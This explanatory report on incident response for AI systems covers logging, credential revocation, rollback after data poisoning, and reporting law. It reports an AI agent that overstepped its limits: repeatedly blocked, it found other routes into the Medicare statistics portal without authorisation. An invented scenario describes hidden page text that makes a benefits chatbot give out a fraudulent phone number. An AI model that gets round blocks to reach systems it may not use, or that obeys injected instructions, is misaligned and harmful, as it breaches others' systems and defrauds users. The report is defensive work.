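Even if all 2,400 hostile letters fail in testing, as many as one in 800 could still succeed in service. The Department of Benefits therefore has to plan for a letter that succeeds, or for an incident nobody tested for. Incident response means noticing the problem, stopping it, finding out what happened and restoring the service. Agencies have done this for ordinary systems for decades, and most of the steps still apply to AI.

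### What changes when an AI asset is involved

After an ordinary break-in, investigators find the flaw, fix it and repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works. A failed repeat proves less with a language model, because a hidden instruction that works only occasionally may fail every time investigators try it, and they could wrongly clear the document that contains it.

The available fixes are also weaker, because the department can't repair the model itself after a prompt injection. It has to remove the document that carried the injection, reword the standing instructions or take tools away. It also has to clean the search index, any notes an agent keeps and any logs that somebody might later use for training.

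An AI agent may cause an incident by going beyond its task, with no attacker involved. Response teams usually look for malware, stolen passwords and a motive, and in such a case they may find none of these. If investigators ask the agent why it did something, its answer is newly generated text, so they need to check it against records of what the agent did.

A department could use two playbooks from 2025, one to decide whom to tell about an AI incident and the other to deal with it. The US agency CISA published the first, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January after two exercises with companies and other governments. It is mainly about sharing information, which is voluntary. It has checklists of what to tell CISA about an incident or a flaw, and explains what CISA does with that information. The second, the *AI Incident Response Framework*, is from the Coalition for Secure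 AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is more technical, and applies the usual stages of incident response to AI systems, with playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned documents.

### Preparing, and keeping the right logs

The department's plan should name the people who may switch the chatbot off without asking permission, and list night-time phone numbers for the supplier, the contractor, the councils and the cloud company. The contract should require the supplier to preserve its records on request. Staff also need to practise the plan, because an untested kill switch may not work.

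Most of the preparation concerns logs, since investigators can't recreate a conversation from the answer alone.

| Record | What to keep | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The question, any attachment, the full prompt and the answer | What the model read and wrote |
| Retrieval | Each passage used, and the version of the page it came from | Where a hidden instruction came from |
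| Tool calls | Every request, including refused ones, and the user it was for | Which records left the register |
| Versions | The model, standing instructions, index, scaffolding and settings | Which system was running at the time |
| Permissions | Each credential issued, changed or withdrawn | What the agent could have reached |
| Network traffic | Connections from the application to outside addresses | Whether data went anywhere else |

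Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but leaves more for a thief to steal. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations after 90 days and keep the other records, which reveal less, for a year or more. Staff should suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. If they use an AI tool to search the logs, it should have no credentials, because the logs also contain the malicious instructions and the tool might follow them.

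To detect attacks, the department can watch for refused tool calls, sudden changes in the chatbot's answers, and look-ups that don't match a signed-in user. It can also plant invented claims in the register and set an alarm on them, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open one. With 1,000 invented claims among two million, a thief who read 10,000 claims at random would have a 99% chance of setting off the alarm. With only 50 invented claims, the chance would be 22%.

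### Revoking an agent's credentials

The department could contain an incident by shutting down only part of the system. It could disconnect the look-up tool and keep the chat open for general questions, or remove the council pages from the index. If staff can't tell how far the problem extends, it is safer to close the whole chat and reopen it in parts.

Disabling an agent's account is only the beginning, because many systems give software a temporary token that keeps working until it expires. An agent that makes ten requests a minute can read 600 records in the last hour of a token's life. The order of work would be roughly this:

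1. Disable the agent's account, so that it can't get new tokens.
2. Cancel the tokens and sessions it already has, or block the agent at the register if the system can't cancel them.
3. Replace every password and key that the agent could have read, including those that belong to other systems.
4. Look for anything the agent created, such as new accounts, scheduled jobs or other agents.
5. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.

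If several agents share a login, the first step stops them all, which is one practical reason to give each agent its own identity.

### Going back to a known good version

A known good version is a combination of model, standing instructions, index, scaffolding, settings and permissions that the department has tested together. If engineers restore last week's index but keep this week's scaffolding, they may create an untested combination. It is easier to save all the parts as one numbered release. The contract should require the supplier to keep the old model available.

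The restore date should come before the first bad change, which may have happened weeks before anyone noticed it. Staff then check each change made since that date and add back the legitimate ones.

For the chatbot, this removes a poisoned document completely, because the model reads documents from the index and doesn't learn from them. But if someone plants false examples among the 40,000 letters used to train the laboratory's letter-sorting tool, deleting them afterwards doesn't change the trained model. Each example has already changed many weights, and nobody can isolate one letter's effect. The laboratory has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the bad letters arrived and retrain it on letters it has checked.

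Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in one of their models. The laboratory could try this with clean letters, but it wouldn't know when the backdoor had gone, because it wouldn't know the trigger. If the laboratory can't tell which letters are bad, it can drop the whole batch they came in and retrain the model on the rest. Losing 2,000 of the 40,000 letters would leave 95% of the data, and retraining a small sorting model takes little computing. Retraining a large commercial model can take months, so its supplier may offer filters instead, and the department would have to decide whether to accept them or change supplier.

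### The benefits chatbot's bad Tuesday

In this invented incident, a criminal has stolen a council employee's password. The department already reviews changed council pages and removes links to unapproved websites.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:10 | The criminal adds invisible text to a council page about late payments. It tells the chatbot to give out a false "payments line" number |
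| 16:40 | A reviewer approves the page, which looks normal |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly job indexes the page, invisible text included |
| 09:10 | A claimant tells the real helpline that the "payments line" asked for her sign-in code |
| 09:35 | A second claimant reports the same thing, and the supervisor phones the duty security officer |
| 09:50 | The officer gets the false number from the chatbot on her fourth try and declares an incident |
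| 09:55 | She replaces the chat with a plain page that has the real number and a warning |
| 10:05 | She disables the look-up tool's account and cancels its sessions, because she can't yet tell whether claims are affected |
| 10:20 | Engineers suspend log deletion and copy the index, logs and settings |
| 11:00 | On an isolated copy, the false number appears in 34 of 100 trials. The retrieval log leads to the council page |
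| 11:40 | The council closes the stolen account, which had edited two other pages |
| 12:30 | A log search finds 312 conversations that showed the number, 64 of them with signed-in claimants |
| 13:15 | Staff phone the 64. Five gave away their codes, and strangers have opened two of their accounts |
| 13:30 | The department locks all five accounts and holds payments to any bank account changed since 02:00 |
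| 14:30 | The register's log shows that the look-up tool returned only signed-in claimants' own records |
| 16:00 | Engineers restore the index from early Monday and add back the department's own changes |
| 17:30 | The false number doesn't appear in 300 trials, which puts its true rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
| 18:00 | The authorising official reopens the chat for general questions, without council pages. Claim look-ups stay off until engineers have issued and tested a new credential |

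The chatbot gave out the number for nearly eight hours, and the department learned of it from its helpline. No alarm went off because the council account was genuine, the page had passed review, and the filter checked links but not telephone numbers. Afterwards, the department could strip invisible text before indexing and allow the chatbot to display only approved numbers.

The wrong answer appeared only 34% of the time, so the officer had a 66% chance of seeing a correct answer on her first try. She might have dismissed the report if she hadn't kept trying. The department can't phone the people behind the other 248 conversations, because general questions need no sign-in. That is good for privacy, but it means the department can only reach them with a public warning.

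### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented real case is the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, which Services Australia runs and which contained no AI. Anthony Albanese gave the government's account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on 24 September. On 18 June, the OpenAI agent researching medical spending was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to the portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual or compromised the agency's wider network.

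In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the breach. According to Information Age's report on them, the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In its notice to Services Australia, OpenAI described the intrusion as limited. It said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

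The incident involved other bodies besides Services Australia. According to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), OpenAI also listed websites and systems linked to the health and welfare institute, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

OpenAI and the government agree on most of the facts. Albanese objected to the delay in notifying the government and to the use of an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI first said it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information, as quoted in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). Four days later it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement and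 the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI had meant to send agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days.

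### Where the time went

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. In Australian time the breach happened early on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days. The table uses Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
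| Email to first triage at Services Australia | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Triage to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Email to the agency's first questions to OpenAI | 10 to 22 September | 12 days |
| Email to public disclosure | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

OpenAI took much longer than the government, but the government also lost time. Services Australia's security operations centre worked around the clock, yet staff checked the inbox for outside warnings only once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, staff began triage on Friday afternoon, and validation started on Monday. At the press conference, a journalist asked Albanese how long the email had sat in the inbox. He answered with 15 September, the date Services Australia notified the national cyber security centre.

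Neither organisation noticed the intrusion in June. In Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, called this the biggest lesson. He argued that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see what its agent is doing to somebody else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

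The email may also have encouraged a slow response because it described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which normally means that somebody could break in, but here an agent already had. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, reaches a similar conclusion about the government as a whole. The government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not for identifying and handling a novel incident like this one. Officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. A simple remedy would be for whoever reads the inbox to check, for every report, whether anyone has already used the flaw, and to phone the sender the same day if so.

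A finding of "no evidence" of access to patient records is reassuring only if the logs that would show it still exist. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 90 days, as the benefits department does with its chatbot's conversations, it would have deleted the records of the breach on about 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the flaw and five days before they first asked OpenAI for details.

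### What followed in Australia

OpenAI told the inquiry that it would now notify affected organisations immediately and monitor models more closely during training. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. The government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

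On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. PM&C had found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It recommended closer exchanges with AI developers, including staff secondments, and asked the government to consider mandatory reporting with time limits. The published recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. A law may follow in 2027. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

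Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would ask whether the company had taken adequate precautions. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A similar offence for AI would give developers a strong reason to supervise their agents, but fear of prosecution could make a company slower to admit a breach unless the law gave credit for prompt reporting.

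### Proposals and laws on reporting

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed an incident reporting system more than a year before the breach, in *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025). Each developer would write a "national security case" for any frontier system it deploys, arguing in a structured way that the system doesn't threaten national security. Anything that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary, and could investigate, demand information and some access to the model's internals, and require changes. The proposal borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

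Britain's AI minister announced on 12 October 2026 that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks and AI-powered threats. Muncaster reports that the changes include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, and ensuring that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. The digital department, the NCSC and UK AISI will also develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Many details are still undecided.

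The European Union imposes several overlapping duties to report incidents. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or sooner in the worst cases, such as within ten days for a death. This duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

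Older laws have shorter deadlines. The NIS2 directive on cyber security requires essential organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The General Data Protection Regulation, as enacted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk. If the Department of Benefits were in the EU and learned at 13:15 on Tuesday that strangers had opened two claimants' accounts, it would have until 13:15 on Friday to report the breach.

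The staged deadlines in NIS2 are a good answer to OpenAI's reason for waiting. A company can send what it knows on the first day, mark it as preliminary and correct it later.

### What counts as an incident

Carla Baker, who directs UK policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that a mandatory regime would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". The Medicare breach shows how much the wording matters.

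| Approach | What triggers a report | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not |
| Apollo Research's proposal | Anything that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case | Perhaps not, because OpenAI had not released the model |
| Australian recommendation | Categories to consider include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" | Yes, if the eventual law keeps this wording |
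| UK plan | Serious incidents and near misses | Probably, depending on the definitions |

The European definition is based on harm, which keeps the number of reports manageable but misses events that signal a risk before any harm occurs. Apollo Research's test is quicker to apply, since a developer only compares an event with a list of claims. But the developer writes that list, so a company that makes few claims will have few events to report. A government could fix this by setting a minimum list of claims, and could extend the reporting requirement to models still in testing.

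Near misses would give a government the earliest warning. The agent's failed attempt at the health and welfare institute, just before it got into the Medicare portal, could count as one. But there could be too many near misses to report individually. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and if one run in a million involved a blocked attempt on an outside system, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Developers could report near misses as monthly totals with a few detailed examples, and keep the 24-hour notice for cases in which an agent got in.

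### Reporting without detection

Baker also objects that reporting will achieve little unless somebody can see what agents are doing as they run. Her company sells security monitoring, but the Medicare dates partly support her. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August and had been required to report it within 24 hours, it would have written to Services Australia by 13 August, 28 days earlier than it did. The requirement would not have shortened the other 55 days of the delay.

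A reporting duty would therefore have removed about a third of the delay. Reports can also improve detection. OpenAI found the Australian breaches by reviewing its old runs, which it did only after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, an American AI company, became known. If developers had to share such cases, others would know what to search for in their own records.

A deadline that starts at discovery does, though, give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because they only have to report what they find. Legislators could require developers to monitor agents that have internet access, or could count the deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. The monitoring rule is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether monitoring exists but would have to argue about what a competent developer would have noticed. The receiving agency also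 needs staff on duty at night and at weekends. Otherwise, a report that met a 24-hour deadline could still go unread for 36 hours.
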